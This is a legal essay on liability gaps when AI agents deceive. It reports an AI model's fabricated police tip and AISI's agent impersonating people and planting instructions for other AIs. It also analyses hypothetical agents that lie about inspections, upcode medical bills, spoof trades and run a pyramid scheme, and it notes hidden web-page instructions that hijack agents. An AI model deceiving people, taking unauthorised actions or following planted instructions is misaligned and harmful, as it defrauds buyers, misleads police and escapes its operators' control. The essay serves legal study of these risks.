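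A regulator can avoid the argument about minds by using a law without a mental element. The most important American example is section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the test the FTC set out in 1983, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

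The mixer message easily meets this test. Passing an inspection matters to buyers, and a reasonable buyer would believe a seller who says a machine passed. The FTC would not have to prove that anyone at the dealer knew about the message or wanted to deceive, or even that the bakery believed it. The test also covers the more careful reply that every mixer goes through inspection, because a true statement can still mislead a reasonable buyer. The FTC has treated small businesses as consumers in past cases, so the bakery would probably qualify.

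The FTC would find it harder to reach the developer, partly because of Ferguson's views. In 2024 the agency acted against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. According to Brinsa, Ferguson thought that the provider of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses breaks the law only if the provider knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use the product unlawfully. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025.

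If the FTC applied that standard to the mixer agent's developer, it would have to prove something about the developer's knowledge after all. The developer's position is worse than Rytr's in one respect, because its product deceived without being asked to, while Rytr's customers would have had to choose to deceive. The FTC could also look at what the developer told the dealer. On the day he dissented in Rytr, Ferguson supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do. A developer that advertised its sales agent as honest might face a similar case.

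European consumer law can reach businesses that were not careless. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice is misleading if it contains false information or is likely to deceive the average consumer, and is also likely to lead that consumer to make a purchase or other transactional decision they would not otherwise have made. National courts and authorities must be able to stop such a practice without proof of intention or negligence. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency advertised that only it could offer certain hotels on certain dates. It had contracts guaranteeing this, but the hotels broke them. The EU's Court of Justice held that the advertisement could be misleading even though the agency had done what professional diligence required. By the same reasoning, a dealer whose AI sales agent misled customers could not defend itself by showing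 that it had tested the agent thoroughly.

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 applies a similar test. Since April 2025 the UK's competition authority has been able to decide, without going to court, that a trader has misled consumers, and to fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover. But both the EU and British rules define a consumer as an individual acting mainly or wholly outside business, so they would not help the bakery, and someone who bought the same mixer for a home kitchen would have a better claim.

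### Decisions on a chatbot and a search engine

Courts and tribunals have begun to reject the argument that a business is not responsible for what its AI system tells people. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page which said that the airline did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied after his trip to Toronto, but Air Canada refused to give him the reduction.

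Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so he had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly gave him untrue information, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money. He did not have to show that the airline knew the answer was wrong. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that it made no difference whether information came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was more reliable than another. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

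Lawyers have given a lot of weight to this small decision, which does not bind any court. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but the airline had offered no information about what kind of chatbot it was. A company that presented test results and monitoring records could better defend itself against a claim of carelessness, even if it lost the argument over whether it was responsible for the chatbot.

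A German court has since gone further in attributing an AI system's words to the company that runs it. On 28 May 2026 the regional court Munich I ruled on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, some of which had wrongly linked two publishing companies to scams. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes a false claim that one publisher ran subscription scams and operated under changing names. According to So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026), the court found that the system had confused the publishers with other companies.

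German law generally makes a search engine liable for other people's content only after someone has notified it of a clear violation. The Munich court treated the summaries as Google's own content, so this protection did not apply. The court also rejected Google's argument that users should check the answers themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that a warning to verify the information was not enough either. The court issued a preliminary injunction that forbids Google to repeat the claims. The marketing news site PPC Land calls the ruling the first of its kind in Germany. Google has said it will appeal.

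The publishers had asked the court to stop the statements. German law does not require fault for such an order, but it generally does for damages, so the ruling leaves open whether Google would have to compensate anyone for a loss.

As far as anyone knows, neither case involved autonomous deception. The Munich system mixed up some companies, and the Air Canada chatbot gained nothing by misstating the bereavement policy. This only slightly weakens the decisions as precedents for cases about lying. If a business is responsible for false statements its software makes by accident, it would be odd to excuse the business when the software makes them because they bring in money.

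### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has written part of this reasoning into a statute. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Defendants may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The developer, operator and user of the sales agent therefore could not defend themselves by arguing that it acted on its own.

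AB 316 does not make any of them liable. The bakery would still have to prove every element of its claim, including loss, causation and, for deceit, scienter. For negligent misrepresentation, it would have to prove that the defendant at least lacked reasonable grounds for believing the statement. The statute expressly allows defendants to bring evidence about causation and foreseeability, and to argue that someone else was partly or wholly at fault.

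The dealer can no longer argue that the agent acted on its own, but it can still make the similar argument that none of its staff knew about the message, which denies an element the bakery has to prove. The developer could add that it had no reason to foresee a lie about mixers. AB 316 will probably matter most in claims for carelessness, where a defendant might otherwise have argued that the agent's independent choice broke the chain of causation between the defendant's mistake and the loss. It does not help prosecutors, since it applies only to civil claims.

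### Who can sue and who gets paid

Section 5 gives the FTC strong powers but gives victims no right to sue. The bakery could complain to the agency, but the agency may proceed only if it thinks a case would be in the public interest, and it is unlikely to bring one over a single bad mixer.

Supporters of this view can reply by pointing to state law. Every state has a consumer protection statute, and nearly all of these statutes let victims sue. Massachusetts also lets businesses sue other businesses for deceptive practices, which would fit the bakery's case. Where losses are too small for individual lawsuits, such as the refunds that the vending-machine agents refused, customers can sometimes sue as a group. This is harder when an agent invents a different excuse for each customer, because a class action requires issues common to its members.

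Getting refunds for consumers is a bigger problem for the FTC. The agency had won a $1.27 billion order against a payday lender that misled its borrowers, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court held unanimously that section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which the FTC had used for decades to obtain such orders, authorises injunctions and not refunds. The FTC can still seek refunds by a slower route. It must first obtain an administrative order against the business, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

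State of mind therefore matters again when the victims seek compensation, although the standard is objective. Anyone who had seen the inspection record would know it was dishonest to tell a buyer that a failed machine had passed. The dealer would reply that a reasonable business in its position would not have known what the agent was writing. The FTC's best answer would be that a reasonable business reads some of its own sales messages, particularly after a complaint.

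The FTC also generally cannot fine a business for a first violation of section 5 alone. If the business breaks an FTC order, it faces penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. A business whose agent sends hundreds of messages a day therefore has a strong incentive to fix the problem after the first case, though the penalties do not compensate anyone for the lies that led to that case. State attorneys general can often seek refunds and penalties under their own laws, without the limits in *AMG*.

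These consumer laws also apply only to trade, and the software maintainer in AISI's test, for example, was not buying anything. Supporters of existing law would turn to other statutes for a case like that, such as hacking laws, but some of those statutes do require intent. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that an agent's actions are not independent of its creators. Ohm nevertheless thinks the hacking laws are poorly suited to agents, because the main federal statute applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer.

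## The view that intent requirements leave some acts with no offender

Ohm's difficulty with the word "intentionally" extends well beyond hacking. Most crimes of lying also require a particular state of mind, and people who see a gap in the law point out that perhaps no human had it. An agent can do something that would be a crime if a person did it, even though everyone behind the agent was careless at worst.

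LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports that Ohm called the Hugging Face attack a concrete example of a problem many people had expected, in which AI agents expose gaps in the laws against cyberattacks. Peterson and Nolette (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, argue that intent requirements can leave some fraud with no offender. They accept Khan's statement that there is no AI exemption to the law, but they doubt that existing laws are adequate. Both are lawyers who defend companies against government enforcement, so they have a professional interest in the answer. The law professor Gabriel Weil makes the related point that negligence lawsuits can fail because an AI system may do serious harm even when its developer took reasonable care.

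The problem is older than today's agents. In *AI Systems Under Criminal Law* (2020), Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor examined how far an AI system could itself meet the requirements of a crime. Their main example was the Random Darknet Shopper, a program that bought random goods on an illegal online market. A group of artists gave it $100 in bitcoin a week to spend, and it bought ecstasy pills and a forged Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized the goods, but prosecutors charged nobody. The artists could have expected illegal purchases, since they had chosen the market. It is harder to identify an offender when the people in charge have tried to prevent harmful actions, as Anthropic had before one of its models wrote to the police.

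### The false tip to Philadelphia police

In July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carried them out. According to Anthropic's account, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred Claude from signing in to websites, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or sending anything "destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms.

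At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia Police Department page with a tip form for a real unsolved killing. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to recall seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, though the page contained no description of a killer. It asked the police to get in touch, but left the name and contact fields empty when it submitted the form.

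The department's system marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip, which came to light on 28 September. The company had been searching its records since the summer for cases in which its models had reached the live internet, but Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that it left lower-risk tests like this one until last. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, describes a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts that found no further incidents as serious as the known break-ins.

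The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut down the test that day and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic says it told them on 8 October and shared the finding as soon as its technical review was complete. It made the incident public on 9 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". In Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they also say technology companies must take all appropriate steps to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

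Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip among cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content for its task, not trying to mislead anyone, but says its view may change. The empty contact fields support Anthropic's interpretation. The tip said "please contact me" but gave no phone number. A liar who wanted the police to follow up would have left contact details, and the omission is what one would expect from text that only had to look like a tip.

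If Anthropic is right, this was not autonomous deception, because misleading the police served no aim of the model. Nobody formed a false belief. But the model had set itself the task of completing a witness form, and it invented a witness to complete it. Its reasons matter less under Pennsylvania's law on false reports, which does not require the police to believe the report or the person making it to gain anything.

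### Who committed the Pennsylvania offence

Section 4906 of Pennsylvania's criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly give the police false information in order to implicate someone else, or to report a crime that one knows did not happen. Neither rule fits the tip, because the killing was real and "someone matching the description" identifies nobody when there is no description. The section also covers people who pretend to give the police information about a crime when they know they have none, which fits the tip almost exactly. This offence is a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of one year in prison.

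Suppose Anthropic had hired a temporary worker to try out forms on random websites, and he had typed the same words. He would have known that he saw nobody near that street, and he would have sent the message to a real police department about a real murder. A prosecutor might let him off with a warning, but could charge him. Saying that it was only an example would be a weak defence unless he honestly believed the form was not live.

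The model completed the outward act by composing and sending the tip. It arguably also knew it had no information, in the behavioural sense that Ward and colleagues use, because it copied the street from the page and made up the sighting. A court would not reach that question, because the offence applies to persons, which in Pennsylvania law includes companies but not software.

The staff are persons, and all of them knew they had no information about the killing. But they did not pretend to have any, because pretending is deliberate and nobody at Anthropic knew about the message to the police until ten weeks after the model sent it.

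A prosecutor would have a better chance of showing that someone took an unjustified risk, but neither negligence nor recklessness is enough for this offence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that earlier reports on its models had described a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Somebody who knew this gave a model access to live web pages without forbidding it to submit forms. The list of prohibited actions helps both sides, because it shows that the staff took precautions and that they had thought about what might go wrong.

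For a company to be guilty of a misdemeanour like this one, Pennsylvania generally requires that its board or a senior manager authorised, requested, commanded, performed or "recklessly tolerated" the offence. Reckless toleration is the closest fit, but there is no offence to tolerate until a person with the required knowledge makes the pretence to the police. That would be true even if a director had heard that test models were filling in forms on government websites and had done nothing. Anthropic did know about the tip after 28 September, but by then it had ended the test. Its delay in telling the police may deserve criticism, but it does not amount to a false report.

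The criminal law could punish a human for sending this tip, but it cannot punish anyone for what the model did. This is a real but small example of the gap, because the police lost almost nothing, mostly thanks to a spam filter. The same message could have done more harm if detectives had spent a week looking for the witness, and the legal analysis would be the same.

### The state of mind that other offences require

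Like the Pennsylvania offence, the main fraud and false-statement laws in the United States and England require more than carelessness, with one important exception in securities law.

| Law | State of mind required | Is negligence enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, false reports to police | Pretending to have information while knowing one has none | No |
| US wire fraud | Intent to defraud | No |
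| UK Fraud Act 2006, false representation | Dishonesty; knowledge that the statement is or might be untrue or misleading; intent to make a gain or cause a loss | No |
| US false statements to the federal government | Knowing and wilful falsehood | No |
| US health-care fraud | Knowing and wilful fraud | No |
| US securities fraud, section 10(b) | Scienter | No |
| US securities sales, section 17(a)(2) and (3) | Failure to take reasonable care | Yes, in civil cases brought by the regulator |
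| US False Claims Act (civil) | Knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard | No |

Wire fraud is one of the most useful charges for American prosecutors because it covers almost any scheme to obtain money or property through lies sent electronically. The mixer message would qualify if a human had written it. Some federal appeals courts allow a jury to find intent to defraud from reckless indifference to whether a statement is true. Prosecutors could use that rule against a manager who had seen the agent lie before and left it running, but not against one who had no reason to suspect it would lie.

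The Fraud Act is slightly easier for the prosecution. Its knowledge requirement is met if a person knows that a statement *might* be misleading, so a dealer whose agent had lied to three buyers would have trouble denying knowledge about the fourth. The prosecution would still have to prove dishonesty and an intent to gain or cause loss. Parliament made sure that the Act covers a person who commits fraud by submitting a false statement to a computer system, but did not deal with a false statement that the system makes up by itself. These fraud offences also protect only certain interests, mainly money and property.

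The federal false-statements law does not require financial loss, but it covers only matters within federal jurisdiction, so it probably would not cover a tip to a city police department. It could cover another incident that Anthropic disclosed. Novaknown, relaying reports of the New York Times' coverage, says that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department form. All were incomplete, and the department processed none. Prosecutors could consider charging an applicant who invented details in such a form, but if an AI system invented them, prosecutors would need a human who knew about the invented details and let the system submit them.

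The exception in securities law comes from *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), a case about a supervisor at a brokerage. Two of his salesmen were falsely telling customers that a lawn-care company was about to produce a new small car. The lawn-care company's lawyer warned the supervisor, but he failed to stop the salesmen. The Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must prove scienter under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act and section 17(a)(1) of the Securities Act. But the SEC need not prove it under section 17(a)(2), which prohibits obtaining money through untrue statements when selling securities, or section 17(a)(3), which prohibits practices that operate as a fraud on the buyer.

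In the Law Commission's example, a company's AI system misleads investors. An English prosecutor would have to show knowledge or recklessness, but in the United States the SEC could bring a civil case by showing that a reasonable company would have checked its system's statements. The SEC could obtain penalties and an order to stop without proving that anyone knew the statements were false. It could not send anyone to prison that way, because a criminal conviction under the securities laws requires a wilful violation.

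### The hospital billing agent

Peterson and Nolette build their argument around a hospital in financial trouble that uses an AI agent to read its treatment files, assign a billing code to each service and send the invoices to the federal government. The agent's instructions are to maximise receipts and avoid breaking the law. After several months, the agent works out that the hospital will not survive unless receipts rise, and starts choosing codes for more expensive services than the patients received.

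A human billing clerk who did this would be committing health-care fraud, which carries up to ten years in prison. The offence requires that a person "knowingly and willfully" carry out a scheme to defraud a health-care programme, and nobody at the hospital did. The managers told the agent to obey the law, and their worst failing was not catching the false codes.

The False Claims Act, a civil statute the federal government uses against contractors and health-care providers who overcharge it, has a lower threshold. It covers anyone who knowingly submits a false claim, but "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the Act does not require intent to defraud. The government can recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each false claim. A hospital submits many claims, so the penalties alone could be ruinous.

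How much this helps depends on what the managers noticed. If government receipts rise by a fifth in a quarter when the hospital has treated no more patients than usual, a finance director who sees the figures and asks no questions may well have acted with reckless disregard. If the agent raises only a few codes a day and the hospital's regular audits miss them, the case is much weaker. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that liability under the Act depends on what the defendant actually thought and believed. A hospital whose managers suspected nothing is probably safe from triple damages, even if a better-run hospital would have found the errors. Peterson and Nolette suggest that civil law could reach people who were merely negligent, but the government would need a different claim to do that.

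The government's money is fairly well protected in this example. The government can seek the return of payments it made by mistake without proving anyone's state of mind. Medicare and Medicaid providers must also return overpayments, generally within 60 days of identifying them, and a hospital that knowingly keeps the money can be liable under the False Claims Act even if the original invoices were innocent. But no one would be punished, so the deterrent effect of a possible prison sentence would be lost.

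Peterson and Nolette add the example of a trading firm whose agent engages in "spoofing", placing orders it intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Congress expressly outlawed the practice in 2010. The firm told its agent to obey securities law, but unknown to the firm, the agent had learned from an older version of the federal code and concluded that spoofing was legal. Here too, the people at the firm are at most negligent for failing to check what the agent had learned. Together, the two examples show that telling an agent to obey the law may protect the humans from conviction even when it doesn't stop the agent from harming the public.

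### Liability for crimes committed through others

The law has long-standing rules for people who use others to commit crimes. A poisoner who has an unsuspecting servant serve the drink is guilty of murder, but the servant, whom lawyers call an innocent agent, is not. Under US federal law (18 U.S.C. § 2(b)), anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they or someone else performed it directly is punishable as a principal.

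This wording works well for software because it does not require the person who causes the act to work through another human being. If the sales manager types "tell them it passed", he has wilfully caused a false statement, even though the agent made it. Pennsylvania's version refers to causing "an innocent or irresponsible person" to act, which fits software less well, but a prosecutor there could treat the software as the manager's tool.

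However, someone must still have a guilty mind. The poisoner is guilty because he knew about the poison. In the hospital, the agent filed the false codes and no human knew about them, so nobody qualifies as a principal under section 2(b). The rule covers people who use machines to commit crimes, and autonomous deception by definition involves no human who asked for the lie.

Accomplice liability has the opposite problem. It requires a crime that somebody else committed, and an AI system cannot commit one. The developer of the mixer agent helped it to lie, in the sense that the lie would have been impossible without the developer's work, but the agent is not an offender. Help alone would not be enough anyway, because federal law requires that accomplices intend to assist the crime and know what they are assisting, and English law is broadly similar. A developer who sells a sales agent to hundreds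 of dealers knows nothing about this particular mixer.

Companies are easier to convict than individuals in some ways. A US federal court can convict a company of a crime that an employee, even a junior one, committed within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Under English law, a company's guilt traditionally depended on the guilt of the few people who represented its "directing mind and will". Since December 2023, companies there have also been liable for economic crimes that their senior managers commit while acting within their authority.

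All of these rules require a guilty human. Peterson and Nolette quote a 2009 federal appeals decision under which corporate criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees". The American practice of adding together what several employees knew does not help much. In the mixer case, neither the inspector nor the manager knew about the false message.

A court could attribute the agent's "knowledge" to the dealer, as it would an employee's, but even Gervais and Nay would not go that far in criminal cases. Nor could a prosecutor simply hold the manager vicariously liable for the agent's crime. Peterson and Nolette cite American decisions that forbid imprisoning people for acts they did not commit, direct, assist or know about. There are narrow exceptions, such as the rule that officers of food and drug companies can be guilty of their companies' misdemeanours, without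 proof of intent, if they had the power to prevent them. But Congress and the courts developed that rule for adulterated food and mislabelled medicines, and it does not extend to fraud in general.

### "The AI Criminal Mastermind"

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes an AI agent that hires people to carry out steps of a crime. It finds them on freelance platforms such as Fiverr or Upwork, or on RentAHuman, a site built to let AI agents pay humans for physical tasks. In February 2026, an agent on RentAHuman advertised for someone to meet "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi.

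In the main scenario, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and goes away. The agent designs a pyramid scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money. It hires one person to register a company, another to arrange its finances and others to organise meetings. Within weeks the scheme is running. The user, who wanted nothing illegal, comes back and is shocked.

Each of the hired people knows only a fragment of the plan, and registering a company or booking a conference room is legal. If the workers do not know what their work is for, English law treats them as innocent agents, and the guilty party would normally be the person who directed them. Here an AI system directed them, and its user asked only for money. The system misleads investors about the scheme and the workers about their jobs.

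Krook considers five scenarios, including users who deliberately order a crime, users nobody can identify and groups of agents that instruct one another. For each, Krook assesses whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired worker would be liable. Of the 20 outcomes, Krook finds the defendant clearly liable in one and not liable in nine. In the other ten, liability depends on what the defendant knew, intended or neglected.

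These figures make the gap look larger than it is. They count defendants rather than crimes, so a case with one guilty user and three innocent parties adds three to the "not liable" count and one to the "liable" count. The AI agent accounts for five of the nine, because it cannot be liable in any scenario, even when the user planned the crime and will go to prison for it. The gap that matters is a crime with no guilty human, and only the scenario with the innocent user clearly involves one.

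Fragmenting a crime is also hard in practice. A pyramid scheme needs people to persuade investors, and anyone who reads the sales pitch will probably see what is wrong with it. Krook accepts that people who suspect the truth and decide not to ask may be liable through wilful blindness. A user who comes back after three weeks, sees what the agent has built and lets it continue is now taking part too. The scenario is most convincing for crimes that need only a few ordinary errands and are over before the user returns.

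Krook also suggests that a user who asks an agent to commit one crime is liable if it commits a worse one, provided the two are of the same kind and the user foresaw that the worse one was possible. English law abandoned that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016), when the UK Supreme Court held that foreseeing an accomplice's crime is only evidence of intending to assist it. A user who asks for a few fake reviews, and whose agent commits a large investment fraud, therefore has a better defence than the paper implies.

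Nobody has yet documented a complete crime in which an AI system did the planning and every human was innocent. The closest real case is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in December 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told a companion chatbot made by Replika that he believed killing her was his purpose, and it replied, "That's very wise." Krook notes that very slight encouragement can make a human an accessory. In one English case, the court said that a man who learns of a plan to kill someone and answers "oh goody" has given enough encouragement. But Chail knew what he was doing and pleaded guilty, so he was not an innocent agent, and his case shows only that an AI system can play the part of an accomplice.

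### When an accident becomes a crime

Defenders of the present law can reply that a crime without a culpable person is an accident. If a car's brakes fail without warning and the car kills a pedestrian, the driver has committed no offence, and few people would call this a gap in criminal law. The victim's family may sue the manufacturer. On this view, the Philadelphia tip was a mishap with a badly designed test. Punishing an engineer for it would be unjust, and punishing the company would mostly punish shareholders who knew even less.

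The comparison with brake failure is a convincing reason not to convict individuals who had no idea what the agent was doing. It fits agents that lie for money less well, because brakes do not fail more often when failure is profitable. The mixer agent's falsehoods favour the dealer, who keeps the proceeds. That is a strong reason to make the dealer pay back the money but a weaker reason to hold the dealer criminally liable, though some lawmakers want new offences for companies that fail to prevent such conduct.

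The other part of the reply is that the deception can count as an accident only once or twice. Once operators learn that their agent deceives people and let it continue, they have the knowledge they lacked the first time. They then resemble the supervisor in *Aaron*, who told no lies himself but had heard about the false statements and was in a position to stop them. If Anthropic had restarted its test on 29 September with the same instructions, a second false tip would have been much harder to call an accident. Instead, it ended the test and, according to Bot Mutiny, turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

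The old common law treated dog owners in much the same way. They were liable for a bite if they already knew that the dog was dangerous, a rule known as "one free bite". Allowing each AI agent one free lie may not be tolerable, because operators don't always recognise the first lie and the next one may be different.

An operator can know that its agent sometimes lies without knowing that a particular message is false. In the simulated businesses that Li and colleagues studied, roughly one email in twelve contained a false factual claim. An operator who saw that figure for its own agent would be practically certain that some of next week's messages would be false, but could not say which. The English Fraud Act can cover this situation because it is enough to know that a statement "might be" untrue. The False Claims Act probably can too, because it covers reckless disregard. Under a statute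 like Pennsylvania's, which requires pretence and actual knowledge, a defence lawyer could argue that the operator did not know the particular message was false. Updates make knowledge harder to prove, because the operator can say that it has replaced the version that lied and that the new one passed its tests.

Many operators will also never hear about the first lie. Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip because it keeps detailed records and was already searching them after more serious incidents. The police had the tip in their own files without knowing it. A small dealer that never reads its agent's messages may learn of a lie only when a customer notices it and complains.

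Wilful blindness covers only some of these cases. Under the usual federal test, which the Supreme Court set out in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, defendants must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A dealer who switches off the message log after the second complaint meets both conditions, but one who never switched it on, because storage costs money and sales were good, probably meets neither.

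## Deception outside the victims and settings the law protects

Clear proof that someone intended a deception does not always make them liable. Suppose the sales manager in the mixer case had read the false message before the agent sent it and been pleased with it. The manager would have no good defence, because the lie took $40,000 from a business that can sue. But if the agent had lied to get something other than money, or had taken $12 each from many people, the manager might not have been held liable, even with the same intent.

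Most of these limits protect human liars too, so they are not liability gaps in the strict sense. But the law could ignore many small or odd lies without much harm, partly because people seldom found them worth the effort. Inventing several strangers and writing their messages is tedious for a person, but AISI's agent did it as one step in a hacking exercise.

### Lies told for something other than money

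The federal wire fraud statute covers schemes to obtain money or property, and the Supreme Court reads those words strictly. In *Ciminelli*, a developer and a board member of a nonprofit conspired to rig bidding in the nonprofit's upstate New York development programme in favour of the developer's company. Prosecutors argued that the nonprofit had lost the right to control its assets because it lacked information it needed to make a decision. The Court reversed the convictions. According to Justia's *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), it held that the fraud statutes protect only traditional property interests, and it worried that the prosecutors' theory had almost no limit.

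Two years later, the Supreme Court decided *Kousisis et al. v. United States* (2025), a case about painting contracts. Stamatios Kousisis and his company had promised Pennsylvania's transport department that they would buy about $6.4 million of supplies from a disadvantaged business, as the contracts required. But that business only passed invoices along, for which it received about $170,000. The painting was satisfactory, and the company made a gross profit of over $20 million. The Court upheld the convictions although the state had lost nothing. By the same reasoning, a salesman who lied about the mixer's inspection to get the bakery's money could be guilty even if the mixer ran perfectly for twenty years, provided the inspection mattered to the sale.

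Under the two cases, a lie is fraud only if the liar tells it to get money. Giving full value for the money is no defense, and a lie told for another purpose does not become fraud because it happens to cost the victim money.

An agent's task often calls for something other than money or property. AISI's agent, for example, sought a maintainer's approval for its code. The Court does not treat lying to a state to get a gaming licence as property fraud, because the lie targets the state's power to regulate. The maintainer is a private person, but his approval is also a decision and not something he owns.

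Lies that waste people's attention are just as hard to bring under existing law. If detectives had spent a week on the false Philadelphia tip, the city would have paid their wages for nothing. In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), officials closed lanes to the George Washington Bridge to punish a local mayor and invented a traffic study as cover. Public employees spent paid hours on the scheme, but the Court held that their labour was an incidental by-product of it, not the aim. The detectives' wasted week would probably count as a by-product too.

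Whether fraud law covers a lie told to gain access to information depends on whether that information is property. The US Supreme Court held in 1987 that a newspaper's confidential business information is its property. An AI agent that poses as an IT technician to obtain a secret customer list may therefore be taking property, but one that poses as a patient to read a private support forum probably isn't.

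Other laws cover some of these deceptions. The offence of lying to the federal government does not require that the liar wanted money, and hacking laws cover many intrusions. Prosecutors also have some freedom in how they describe a scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) suggests that the *Ciminelli* convictions might have survived if the prosecutors had concentrated on the contract money rather than the missing information. A prosecutor could try the same approach with a commercial agent, since its operator usually hopes to make money eventually, whatever the agent lies about. But property must play more than "some bit part" in the scheme, and if an agent lies to a building inspector so that the dealer can open a second showroom, the lie is only remotely connected to anyone's money.

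### When the party deceived is a machine

Suppose the bakery also uses an agent. The dealer's agent tells the bakery's purchasing agent that the mixer passed, the purchasing agent pays, and nobody at the bakery reads the messages. In Ward and colleagues' behavioural sense, the purchasing agent believed the lie, because it acted as though the mixer had passed. The idea that a machine can be deceived has been harder to accommodate in law.

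English criminal law addressed this problem in 2006. Under section 2(5) of the Fraud Act, a person can make a false representation by submitting it to a system designed to receive or respond to communications, with or without human intervention. The *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* (2006) give the example of someone who enters a number into a chip-and-PIN machine. The Law Commission had thought it unclear whether a person could make a representation to a machine, but had considered such a provision unnecessary. The government included one, in general terms, because it seemed artificial to treat a lie to software differently from a false letter that no human ever reads. The offence also does not require anyone to believe the lie. A dishonest dealer could therefore commit fraud by lying to the bakery's purchasing agent, just as he could by lying to the baker, though the prosecution would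 still have to prove his state of mind.

A civil claim for deceit is less certain because the victim must have relied on the statement. The bakery would argue that it relied through its software, which it had set up to act on sellers' answers. A court should accept this, since otherwise a seller could lie freely to any customer that had automated its purchasing. It is harder to say when reliance through software is justified. A human buyer might have asked to see the inspection certificate, and the dealer would argue that the bakery took the risk of using software that was easy to deceive.

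Some tricks work only on machines. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an article in which Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, warns that hidden instructions on a web page could make an AI agent buy things its user did not want. AISI reports that its agent tried something similar during the hacking exercise, planting malicious instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might find and follow them.

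Consumer law does not easily cover these tricks. The FTC asks whether a practice would mislead a reasonable consumer, but a reasonable consumer would never see white text on a white background. Text that only says "select this product" also makes no false claim. Busch adds that European disclosure rules assume that a person reads product information and thinks about it.

The UK's competition authority starts from the position that consumer law applies whether people decide for themselves or delegate the decision to a bot, according to Malloch and Rust (2026) in *Custobots and consumer law*. This is sensible, since the consumer loses the same money either way. But Malloch and Rust, who write for the law firm Linklaters, ask whether legal tests that refer to an "average consumer" will still work when software acts for both buyer and seller.

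Payment law has a more definite gap. British banks must generally refund a payment that the customer did not authorise. Since October 2024 they have also had to reimburse most consumers whom a fraudster tricks into authorising a bank transfer, initially up to £85,000 per claim. Suppose a woman lets an AI assistant pay her bills, and a fake invoice fools it into sending £3,000 to a fraudster. Her bank can argue that she authorised the payment by giving the assistant the power to make it, and that nobody tricked her because she never saw the invoice. Coyle warns in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* that such losses may not be covered by consumer protection, payment law or product liability.

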